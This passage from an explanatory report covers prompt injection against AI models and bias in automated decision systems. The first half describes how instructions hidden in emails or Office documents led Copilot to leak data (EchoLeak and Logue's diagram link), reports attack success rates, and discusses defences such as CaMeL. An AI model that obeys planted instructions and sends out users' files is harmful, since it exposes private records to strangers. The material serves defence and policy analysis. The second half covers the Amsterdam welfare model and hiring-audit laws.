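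Microsoft's handling of the months before the repair is harder to defend. Outsiders had detected the fault and Microsoft was assessing it, but Copilot remained in service. Customers could not contain the risk, or follow NIST's advice to deployers about switching off a risky system, because nobody had told them about the fault. Such secrecy is normal, since an early announcement would also have informed attackers. The failed repair attempt in April also shows why verifying a fix should be a separate step.

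A provider can break an attack chain like EchoLeak at any stage. It can train the filter to recognise the wording, keep outside email away from sensitive files, or block connections from answers to unknown addresses. Any one of these changes defeats the attack as Aim described it. But Copilot is useful because it reads incoming mail and internal files together, so an attacker can look for different wording, a different kind of document or a different way to send the data out.

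In October 2025 the researcher Adam Logue described another leak in the same product, which Microsoft had already fixed. Logue had hidden instructions in an Office document, and the data leaked when the user clicked a link in a diagram. Microsoft's fix was to disable links in such diagrams. As far as anyone outside Microsoft can tell, both fixes worked, but neither would have prevented the other leak.

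### What the success rates measure

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published tests of "agent hijacking", its term for indirect prompt injection against an agent. The institute used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces in which an agent encounters planted instructions while carrying out a user's task. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time. The strongest attack already in the test set succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers, who attack a system to test it, then devised new attacks for this model, and the strongest succeeded 81% of the time.

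Both tests used the same model, so the 11% result reflected the age of the attacks at least as much as the security of the agent. A software firm learns mainly that old attacks fail when its agent gets a low score on a published test set. The institute also repeated each attack 25 times, because a model's answers vary, and the average attack success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

Published success rates seem to contradict each other because some count single attempts and others count repeated attempts. In a 2025 competition reported by Zou and colleagues, participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents and succeeded about 60,000 times, or in roughly 3% of attempts. Vassilev cites the same competition as evidence that attacks on agents succeed almost every time. Both descriptions are fair, because attackers could keep trying and succeeded against nearly every agent within 100 tries.

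When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it reported how often prompt injection attacks succeeded on a test built by the security firm Gray Swan. An attacker succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. The lower figure suggests that some scenarios resist almost all attacks while others are quickly compromised. The software firm would therefore benefit from finding out which of the assistant's tasks are most vulnerable, since an average would hide them.

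Developers have replaced these models several times since, so the percentages are a poor guide to how today's agents perform. The relation between the figures should hold for longer. A success rate means little unless the tester also reports how many attempts the attacker had and whether they could adapt to the defence.

In early 2026 NIST asked the public how to secure AI agents, and in March it received more than 80 substantive comments. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a summary for the Technology Policy Institute, Wallsten and Lam (2026) report that commenters most often ranked indirect prompt injection as the top threat. Two think tanks cited research in which attackers who adapted to a defence beat it more than 90% of the time. Those attackers were researchers with time, skill and knowledge of the defences, so the figure is closer to a worst case than to what an insurer should expect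 from an ordinary criminal. However, criminals can copy published methods and can also use AI to search for new ones.

### Can anyone solve it?

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a blog post titled *Prompt Injection Is Not SQL Injection (It May Be Worse)*. The NCSC objected to the comparison, which NIST and many others had made, because it encourages people to expect the same kind of fix for language models, which have no boundary between commands and data. It warned that prompt injection may therefore never be fully mitigated, and advised organisations to limit the damage an attack can do. It also suggested that a language model may be the wrong tool where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

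Developers largely agree that prompt injection is likely to persist. In December 2025 OpenAI compared it to scams and social engineering, and said it was unlikely ever to be fully "solved". In November 2025 Anthropic reported cutting the success rate of attacks on its browser agent to about 1%, but said that this was still a meaningful risk and that no browser agent is immune. These statements are probably sincere, because both companies sell agents and the statements give customers a reason to hesitate. The companies do also benefit from lowering expectations, since customers are less likely to blame a provider for a problem that everybody considers permanent.

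"Cannot be solved" refers to making a model that always ignores planted instructions. The prospects are better for building a system that stays safe even when the model follows them. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, presents one such system, CaMeL. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan. A second model reads the untrusted text but cannot take any action. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks actions that break a fixed policy. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo with provable security, compared with 84% for a system without the defence.

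Losing seven percentage points of usefulness may be worthwhile for an insurer that handles medical records. But the guarantee is limited, because a planted sentence could still make the second model write a false summary of a claim, and a claims handler could then reject the claim without any software breaking a rule. Someone also has to write the policies, and if a policy requires staff to approve every action, they will soon approve actions without reading them.

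Many comments to NIST recommended something similar. According to Wallsten and Lam's summary, the AI company Perplexity, the security firm CrowdStrike and others called for at least one "deterministic" control outside the model, meaning a rule that ordinary software applies the same way every time. The most common recommendations were to give an agent only the permissions it needs, isolate it from other systems and control what it does while it runs. Commenters also wanted human approval to depend on the stakes. The e-signature company Docusign gave the example of an agent that renews a $1 million contract with nobody checking.

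The insurer could apply this kind of control by setting its mail server to let the assistant write only to addresses already on the claim file. If an email then caused the model to try to send medical records to a stranger, the server would block the message. But a claimant's new lawyer would have to wait for a member of staff to add their address, and the rule would not stop the assistant from sending one claimant's records to another claimant on the same file.

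Some of this agreement reflects what the commenters sell. Companies that manage digital identities recommended giving agents identities, and Cognition, which makes a coding agent, argued for one method of isolation. Wallsten and Lam point out that whichever design NIST adopts could become the default that other firms have to design for, and that voluntary standards tend to appear later in negligence cases, government contracts and insurance terms. Still, the argument for a control outside the model follows from the missing boundary that the NCSC described, regardless of who makes the argument.

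### Vassilev's argument from Gödel

Apostol Vassilev, the NIST computer scientist who co-wrote the agency's attack catalogue, has tried to prove that the weakness is permanent. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which no finite set of consistent rules can prove every truth of arithmetic. The paper treats a system's guardrails, which include its filters, safety training and limits on actions, as a "checker". This is a program that accepts a statement only when it can verify a proof of it. Vassilev uses a version of Gödel's theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, and the argument runs as follows:

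1. There are infinitely many prompts that a policy forbids. If there were a longest one, an attacker could add a harmless sentence to it and get a longer one.
2. Choose a large number *n*, and consider the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than *n* bits". There are only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement must therefore be true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
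3. Now write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof of that statement for some prompt. The program then outputs the prompt and stops.
4. This search program is short. Only the number *n* changes, and writing it down takes about log₂ *n* bits, or 20 bits if *n* is a million. If the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits, the total is about 10,020.
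5. If the search ever stopped, a program of 10,020 bits would have output a prompt that supposedly no program under a million bits can output. So it never stops, and the checker can never verify the statement for any prompt, although it is true of infinitely many.

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy. A second theorem extends this to real models, which can process only a limited amount of text at once. Vassilev notes that no organisation could test every text that fits within that limit. Even a 100-token prompt, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible versions.

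The conclusion goes further than the proof. The checker cannot verify a statement about the length of computer programs, but a mail filter never has to. The filter has to decide whether an email contains instructions aimed at the assistant, and none of the five steps identifies an email on which it must fail. A useless filter that blocked every email would stop every attack, so a theorem about real filters would have to account for the legitimate mail they let through, which this proof does not do. For models with a finite limit, a complete list of harmful prompts exists in principle, but nobody could ever compile it. This has little to do with Gödel, but it is an excellent practical reason to expect attacks to get through.

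Even if one accepts the theorem's conclusion, it establishes only that some successful attack exists. It gives no estimate of how many attempts an attacker would need, which could be ten or ten billion, or of how much damage the attack would do. An assistant that can only draft replies for a human to send does much less damage when an attack succeeds than one that sends them itself.

NIST's headline presented the proof as support for continuous monitoring and updating, but Vassilev's own advice is more modest. He says defenders should keep searching for new attacks and updating their guardrails, because the proof doesn't show attackers how to write a successful prompt and a new rule can defeat attacks that worked against the old ones. This is good advice, but the agent-hijacking tests support it better than the proof does, because they showed a defence that looked adequate against known attacks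 failing against new ones.

Monitoring may also detect an attack too late to undo the harm. An assistant can send ten medical reports in a few seconds. If a monitor raises an alarm the next morning, the insurer can warn the claimants but cannot get the reports back. In its comment to NIST, the software company Elastic proposed monitors that learn an agent's normal behaviour, isolate the agent when it departs from that behaviour, and reverse its actions before the damage spreads. This could work for changes to a database, but not for an email that a stranger has read. If some attacks will always get through, the case for restricting what an assistant may do is at least as strong as the case for monitoring it. Other commenters considered continuous monitoring essential but told NIST that standards for logging agents' actions were underdeveloped.

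### How long the guidance took

NIST noticed prompt injection early. Its AI Risk Management Framework appeared in January 2023, four months after Willison named the attack, and lists other security concerns, such as poisoned training data and stolen models. NIST published the first draft of its attack catalogue on 8 March 2023. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Oprea and Vassilev, 2023) mentions prompt injection as a recent and effective way to make chatbots misbehave.

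NIST's draft covers prompt injection in a few lines near the end. Its glossary defines the term as malicious instructions that make a system write about a topic its designers have prohibited, which describes a jailbreak. The definition would not cover an email that makes an assistant forward medical records, although Greshake and colleagues had published a paper on indirect prompt injection two weeks earlier. The final version, from January 2024, has separate sections on direct and indirect attacks and their defences. Risk managers could therefore learn the attack's name from NIST after six months, but an explanation that fitted an email assistant took 16 months.

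Two non-profits also track attacks on AI. Volunteers at the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publish ranked lists of software risks. MITRE, which runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, an online catalogue of techniques for attacking AI, with case studies. The table counts the months from September 2022.

| Date | Publication | Months | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
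| March 2023 | NIST attack catalogue, first draft | 6 | A brief mention and a narrow definition |
| August 2023 | OWASP list for language model applications | 11 | Ranked first of ten risks |
| Autumn 2023 | MITRE ATLAS | 13–14 | An entry for the technique |
| January 2024 | NIST attack catalogue, final | 16 | Sections on direct and indirect injection |
| July 2024 | NIST Generative AI Profile | 22 | A description of both forms, under information security |
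| March 2025 | NIST attack catalogue, new edition | 30 | A new section on the security of agents |
| November 2026 | NIST attack catalogue, draft | 50 | A focus on attacks against agents |
| December 2026 | NIST draft framework 2.0 | 51 | A new focus on agents and generative AI |

The draft in the last row may cover prompt injection only as part of a wider subject, since gHale reports the new focus but does not mention prompt injection. In a slide presentation, Vassilev lists agents among the additions to the March 2025 edition, so NIST did not take more than four years to consider them, as the November 2026 draft alone might suggest. The 2025 edition also introduced an index that gives each attack a code, such as NISTAML.015 for indirect prompt injection, so that a contract or test report can refer to exactly one attack. According to NIST, the 2026 draft adds a separate index of attacks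 on agents.

OWASP and MITRE revise their lists more often than NIST. OWASP corrected its list in October 2023, issued a new edition in November 2024 and published a separate list for agents in December 2025, 11 months before NIST's agent-focused draft. MITRE updates ATLAS several times a year and added a group of agent-specific techniques in autumn 2025. Both can move quickly because each change is small. Readers can take in a new ATLAS entry without rereading the rest, whereas a new edition of NIST's catalogue is a long document that goes through public comment. The drawback of OWASP's speed is that its rankings rest heavily on volunteers' judgement, and an insurer cannot tell from a high rank how likely an attack is.

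*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) finds that ATLAS, NIST's catalogue and the OWASP lists each cover only some of the threats. It offers Cisco's own framework as a remedy, but that framework will also need updating.

The delay in guidance harmed some organizations more than others. When Aim reported EchoLeak, NIST's description of indirect prompt injection was a year old, OWASP had ranked prompt injection first for 17 months, and Microsoft had already built a filter against it. Faster guidance would hardly have helped Microsoft, which knew about the attack but had defended against it imperfectly. It could have helped an insurer buying its first email assistant in early 2024. If the insurer's risk manager relied on NIST's main framework, nothing in it would have prompted them to ask what the assistant does when a stranger's email contains instructions. That risk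 was covered in a technical catalogue that risk managers at insurance companies had little reason to open.

Comments on the new draft catalogue close on 18 December 2026. NIST took ten months to finalize its first draft. At the same pace, the edition on agents would be final in September 2027, five years after Willison named prompt injection.

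## Bias that appears in use

A single decision rarely proves bias, whereas one leaked email is enough to prove that a prompt injection attack has worked. Suppose the insurer also uses a screening tool that scores applicants for call-centre jobs and selects 30% of the men and 24% of the women for interview. A woman who gets no interview cannot tell whether the tool treated her unfairly, because it turned down most of the men as well. The gap is visible only if somebody collects the totals for men and women.

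In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum called a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. Random mistakes don't count under this definition, and neither does a consistent difference with a good reason behind it. They sorted bias by its origin:

- Pre-existing bias comes from society or from the people who commission and build a system. If the insurer's managers used to favour men and the vendor trains the tool on their choices, the tool will favour men too.
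- Technical bias comes from the design. A screen that lists applicants alphabetically, 20 at a time, favours people called Adams.
- Emergent bias arises once people use the finished system. One of their examples is a cash machine with long written instructions in a neighbourhood where many people cannot read.

A developer can look for pre-existing and technical bias before release, but emergent bias may not exist yet. The categories are harder to separate in practice, because a pre-existing bias that testers missed also appears in use.

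### Three routes to emergent bias

Bias arises most simply when the people a system is used on change. The vendor might have trained the screening tool on applicants in one city, nearly all of whom went to local schools. The insurer then opens an office in a region with many immigrants, and the tool gives low scores to people whose foreign qualifications rarely appeared in its training data. The software has not changed, and it may still work as well as before in the first city.

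Bias can also arise when people use a system for something its makers never planned. Suppose the hiring tool gives higher scores to applicants with an unbroken work history, because past recruits with one tended to stay longer. A manager then uses the scores to decide which existing staff to promote. People who took a year off to look after children, most of them women, become less likely to be promoted. The vendor's fairness tests do not cover promotions, and the vendor may never learn that anyone uses the scores this way.

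Feedback, which occurs when a system's outputs shape the data that people later use to judge or retrain it, is harder to spot. For example, a welfare office might receive 1,000 applications from each of two districts, North and South, with serious errors in 10% of the applications from each. If staff happen to investigate 200 from North and 100 from South, they find 20 errors in North and 10 in South. A model trained on those totals will treat errors as twice as common in North. If the office then divides its investigations in proportion to recorded errors, it will keep investigating North twice as much, and each year's records will seem to confirm the model's estimate. If it instead sends every investigator to the district with the most recorded errors, it will stop checking South and never discover that the two districts have the same error rate.

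The office could avoid this by dividing errors by investigations, which gives 10% in both districts. This works only while the office still investigates some applications from each district, so it helps to pick a few at random. An employer has a similar problem because it sees the work of only the people it hired. If the tool rejects good applicants from one group, the employer will have no record of their work to use in correcting the tool. Rao and colleagues list capturing feedback loops between people and AI among the open difficulties in monitoring. The EU AI Act has a rule on such loops in high-risk systems that keep learning.

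### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam's welfare model, Smart Check, is an unusually well-documented case because the city tried to prevent bias before release and then checked for it afterwards. The city began designing the model in 2019 to choose which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted to run fewer investigations and find wrongdoing in a larger share of them.

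Smart Check scored each application using 15 pieces of information, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and flagged any application that scored above 0.56. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations.

The city also had to decide what "fair" meant. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* uses the city's code and data to compare four measures for the original model. In the table, a "sound" application is one that did not warrant investigation.

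| Measure | Question | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of the group does the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | Of the applications it flags, what share are sound? | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | What share of the whole group does it flag wrongly? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Of the sound applications, what share does it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |

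Dutch applicants do worse on the false discovery rate, and non-Dutch applicants do worse on the other three measures. Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

That choice ruled out equality on some other measures. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share of sound applications in each group, which is 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for non-Dutch ones. Suppose the city lowered the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.7%, the same as the Dutch figure. The false positive rates would still be 26% for Dutch applicants and 34% for non-Dutch ones, because a smaller share of the non-Dutch applications are sound. Engineering cannot remove this conflict while the groups differ in their share of sound applications. Even that difference is uncertain, since it rests on the judgement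 of caseworkers who may have been harsher on one group.

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff rechecked the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also examined its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

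To correct the model, the team reweighted the training data so that some examples influenced the model more, as if they appeared several times. They gave more weight to Western applicants who had warranted investigation and to non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the opposite cases. After retraining, the false positive shares for Western and non-Western applicants were almost equal. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city stated in *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

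### What happened in the live pilot

Amsterdam then piloted the model on nearly 1,600 real applications over a few months in 2023. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June to August, while the Algorithm Register entry gives April to July. The model was biased again, but against different groups. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that deserved scrutiny.

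The model probably flagged too many people because more than half of the past investigations in its training data were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of all applicants. If 7% is close to the true share of applicants who warrant investigation, and the people investigated were otherwise similar to applicants in general, a score of 0.56 from a model trained on data where half the cases are positive corresponds to a probability of only about 9% among ordinary applicants. A higher threshold would have prevented much of the excess flagging.

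Nobody has established why the bias changed direction. The 2023 applicants may have differed from those of 2021, the reweighting may have overcorrected, or the staff who decided which flags were wrong may have introduced their own biases. Only the first explanation involves a changed population in the strict sense.

The size of the gap between men and women is also uncertain. If the pilot covered 800 of each and the model wrongly flagged about 10% of them overall, a 22% relative difference would mean roughly 11% of women and 9% of men. Chance alone would produce a gap that large nearly one time in five. If the model wrongly flagged about 30% overall, the same relative difference would mean 33% and 27%, a gap that chance would be unlikely to produce.

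Lighthouse Reports also found that the original model was more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents, and that the reweighting widened the gap. The city told reporters that its bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that correcting for migration background could leave smaller groups, such as migrant women, worse off.

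The project team wanted about 12 more months to refine the model. The team's manager, Paul de Koning, conceded that the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later told the council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a model with enormous bias. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

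Stopping the model did not remove bias from the process, because Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, who by its own analysis were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, reasonably objected to this. Accounts differ on whether the city could have compared the model with the caseworkers during the pilot. Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, whereas Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the earlier screening, leaving nothing to compare it with. But the model flagged more people without finding errors more reliably, so Groot Wassink had good reason to stop it even if it was no more biased than the caseworkers.

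### How long it takes to see a gap

Amsterdam could compare groups after a few months because the model scored every applicant in a large city. The insurer's screening tool handles far fewer people. To work out how many it needs, the insurer has to choose two error rates. It might accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when no gap exists, and want an 80% chance of noticing a gap that does. Statisticians call these 5% significance and 80% power, and together they put a factor of about 7.85 in the standard formula. For selection rates of 30% and 24%, the number needed in each group is:

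7.85 × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.24 × 0.76) ÷ (0.30 − 0.24)² ≈ 855

If 50 men and 50 women apply each month, that takes about 17 months. Each month, three fewer women get an interview than would at the men's rate, or about 51 in all. Even after 17 months, the insurer has a one in five chance of missing the gap.

The number of applicants needed depends heavily on the size of the gap, because the formula divides by the gap's square. If the tool picked 30% of men and 15% of women, about 118 applicants per group would be enough, and the insurer would have them in under two and a half months. If it picked 30% of men and 27% of women, the insurer would need about 3,550 per group, which would take nearly six years.

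Checking every month and reacting to the first significant result raises the chance of at least one false alarm from 5% to nearly 25% after 17 checks. Statistical methods can account for repeated checks, but they require stronger evidence at each one. Software changes also make the gap harder to detect. If the vendor releases a new model every three months, each version scores only about 150 applicants per group, and the chance of detecting the gap in any one version is only slightly better than one in five.

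By pooling data from 20 customers the size of the insurer, the vendor would collect 855 cases per group in less than a month. But pooled figures can hide a bias that occurs at only one employer, the kind that a changed population or an unplanned use would produce. Pooling also requires every customer to send back its results.

In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, researcher Hilde Weerts argues that people can really identify discrimination only after it has occurred. The arithmetic supports a version of this claim for modest gaps, where the evidence consists of people the system has already treated unfairly.

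### The four-fifths rule and missing data

US employers have used a simpler test, the four-fifths rule, since 1978. A group's selection rate is a warning sign if it is less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, treats this as a rule of thumb. The insurer's tool just passes, because 24% is exactly 80% of 30%.

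The ratio is easy to calculate, but it doesn't account for the number of people involved. If ten men and ten women apply and the tool picks three men and two women, the women's selection rate is 0.67 of the men's, and picking one more woman would bring the ratio to 1. A large employer that picks 30% of 50,000 men and 25% of 50,000 women gets 0.83 and passes, although the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Users who treat 0.80 as a pass mark will therefore miss real gaps and act on accidental ones. The federal guidelines allow for both situations, so the ratio is only a starting point.

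Such comparisons require knowing who belongs to which group, and employers often don't know this. Applicants can decline to state their race, and a company may avoid asking about disability or religion because it doesn't want to seem to use the answer. Privacy law restricts what organisations may collect and share, though the EU AI Act makes a limited exception for correcting bias. When Lighthouse Reports analysed Smart Check, Amsterdam could not share individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and returned the totals. This protected applicants' privacy, but the journalists had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own results.

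Some organisations guess which group a person belongs to from their name and address. Wrong guesses make a gap look smaller than it is. If the insurer guesses wrong for 20% of men and 20% of women, it will see rates of 28.8% and 25.2%, a gap of 3.6 points when the true gap is 6. It would then need about 2,380 people per group to detect the gap, or nearly four years of applications.

### New York City: a duty to audit

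New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, was the world's first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). It covers automated tools that employers use in hiring or promotion. As DCI Consulting's *NYC Local Law 144* summarises it, an employer must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year and must publish the results on its website. The results include impact ratios, which the four-fifths rule also uses. The employer must also tell applicants that it uses the tool, what the tool assesses and how to request an alternative.

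An annual audit is better suited to finding pre-existing bias than emergent bias. If the insurer opens its new office a month after the audit, up to 11 months can pass before the next one. A year of applications also gives only 600 people per group, so if the true ratio were exactly 0.80, the audited figure would fall below 0.80 by chance about half the time. *Null Compliance* also points out that the audit covers only race and gender and measures only differences in outcomes, so it would not reveal that a tool had started to reject older or disabled applicants.

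If an audit finds a low ratio, the employer has to publish it. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark and does not require the employer to repair the tool or stop using it, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 each year and still comply. Other laws prohibit discrimination in hiring, and a rejected applicant could use the published figure in a lawsuit. The city may have expected the threat of lawsuits to make employers repair their tools.

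Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes an investigation in which researchers checked 267 employers and found 14 audit reports and 12 notices. In most of the published audits, the tools passed the EEOC's threshold, although other research suggested that many hiring tools do not. The researchers inferred that employers were more likely to post favourable results, and that a company's lawyers might consider it safer to break Local Law 144 than to give a plaintiff evidence. Their evidence for this was missing documents. Some employers without an audit may have had no tool that the law covers, but applicants and other outsiders cannot tell which.

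Enforcement has been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's complaint handling and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. A vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that the comptroller's staff found at least 17 problems at 32 companies where the department's own review had found one. It also reports that the city correctly routed three of the audit's 12 test calls to report a complaint.

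The city has promised to improve enforcement, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Better enforcement should produce more audits, but it would not by itself lead to more repairs, because the department can only enforce existing duties and repair is not one of them.

### Colorado: notice, review and no audit

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists impact assessments among the duties the legislature dropped. The legislature also dropped a duty that applied specifically to bias found after release. It would have required deployers to tell the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that their system had caused discrimination.

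Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave that date on 20 November. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, housing, credit and public benefits. Insurers that already follow the state's separate rules on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business, but the law still covers their hiring. The insurer's screening tool would therefore fall under the law if the insurer recruited in Colorado.

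The insurer would have to tell applicants that it uses the tool. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it would have to explain in plain language what part the tool played. The applicant could then ask the insurer to correct wrong personal data, but could not demand a correction to the score itself. The applicant could also ask for a review, "to the extent commercially reasonable", by a trained person with authority to change the decision. The insurer would keep records for three years. The vendor would have to describe the tool's known limitations, provide instructions for monitoring it, and tell customers about significant updates within a reasonable time.

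These rights can help an applicant whose file contains a mistake, but they are a poor way to find emergent bias. Of the 50 women who apply in a month, the tool rejects 38, three more than it would at the men's rate. A reviewer who reads all 38 files may find each rejection defensible, because nothing identifies the three women who would otherwise have had an interview. The insurer could learn more by recording how often reviewers overturn decisions for each group, but the act does not require it to.

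The Colorado act also does not require anyone to test for bias, monitor for it or repair it. A company that finds bias still faces the state's existing discrimination laws. The act confirms that developers and deployers can both be liable under those laws, divides liability between them according to fault, and voids most contract terms that would pass one company's liability to the other. This gives developers a financial reason to care about what happens after the sale. But the act does little about companies that never look for bias and so have no unfavorable results for anyone to find.

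Only the attorney general can enforce the act's new duties. If a violation seems fixable and was not knowing or repeated, the company gets 60 days to fix it before the attorney general can sue. A company could easily add a missing notice in that time. The legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra employee. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from the privacy group EPIC, criticises the act's many exemptions and the lack of any right for individuals to sue.

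Businesses have complained about uncertainty instead. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that the attorney general had promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" without defining them. The Chamber asked for at least 12 months between the release of the final rules and the date the first duties take effect. Emergent bias is seldom intentional, so under the attorney general's policy a company that failed to notice it would initially face little risk of enforcement.

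California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day and apply mainly to tools that replace human judgement. Zweifel-Keegan explains that businesses must offer an opt-out or a human appeal, but that a hiring tool can be exempt if it only assesses ability to do the job, without unlawful discrimination. An employer that relies on this exemption ought to have evidence that its tool qualifies, which is a better reason to test than anything in Colorado's act.

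### Why repair is slower than a security patch

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak for every customer in about five months. Amsterdam found bias in Smart Check in May 2022 and abandoned the model 18 months later, in November 2023, without having fixed the bias.

The difference arises partly because people at Microsoft agreed on the goal, which was to stop Copilot from sending files to strangers. A team repairing a biased model has to choose between conflicting measures, and its choice can make things worse for another group, as the reweighting did for parents. The choice is as much political as technical, so a city council or an employer may reasonably want time to make it.

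The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from using different cut-off scores for different sexes or races, so the insurer cannot use a lower pass mark for women as a quick fix. The vendor has to find what causes the gap. If the tool penalises career breaks, removing that factor may take an afternoon. If the cause is spread across hundreds of small correlations, the vendor may have to collect new data and retrain the model.

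Somebody then has to check that the repair worked. A security team can attack the patched system the same day. The vendor can and should run a similar test by scoring last year's applicants with both the old and new versions. Because both versions score the same people, even a small change in selection rates shows up quickly. But Smart Check looked fair on past applications and then failed on new ones, so the insurer also has to monitor the repaired tool in use. Detecting a six-point gap would take roughly another 17 months, and if the repair has failed, about 51 more women will miss an interview before the insurer can be confident that it failed.

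Containment can be much faster than repair. The insurer can stop using the scores on the day it suspects a problem, as NIST's guidance on switching systems off would suggest, and have staff read every application. That costs money, and staff may be biased too, as Amsterdam's caseworkers show. It also doesn't help the women the tool has already rejected. Local Law 144 does not require an employer to contact them. Colorado's act would give each of them a chance to ask for a review when the rejection arrives, but the insurer would not have enough data to tell her about the possible bias until many months later.

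## The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a biased hiring tool to repair it, while New York City's hiring law and Colorado's act do not require anyone to do so. The EU act also sets deadlines for reporting serious harm to the authorities. In 2026, lawmakers postponed these duties for hiring tools until 2 December 2027.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the current text. A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III lists the uses, which include recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking, public benefits and the pricing of life and health insurance. Annex I lists product safety laws for goods such as lifts, toys and medical devices. AI in those goods is high-risk if it affects safety and the product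 needs an outside assessment. The insurer's screening tool falls under Annex III. A provider can argue that a listed system is not high-risk because it does only minor preparatory work, but not if the system profiles people, as a tool that scores applicants almost certainly does.

### From suspicion to repair

Suppose the insurer recruits in the EU and its screening tool starts to pick fewer women than men. The first duties fall on the insurer, which as deployer must follow the vendor's instructions for use, assign trained staff with the authority to oversee the tool, keep its logs and monitor its operation under Article 26. The vendor's instructions set the standard for that monitoring. If they require quarterly comparisons of selection rates, the insurer must make them, but if they only advise customers to look out for unusual results, it can comply without learning much about the disparity.

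The minimum period for keeping logs is six months. The insurer needs about 17 months of applications to detect a six-point gap, so an employer that deletes its logs after six months may never have enough data. But Article 26 calls for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and a regulator could reasonably read that as requiring a longer period for a hiring tool.

Financial institutions, which would normally include an insurer, count as meeting the monitoring duty if they follow the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. Those rules mainly concern whether a firm is sound and well run, so following them may not show whether a tool favours men. This concession covers only monitoring, and the insurer still has to act on a risk it knows about.

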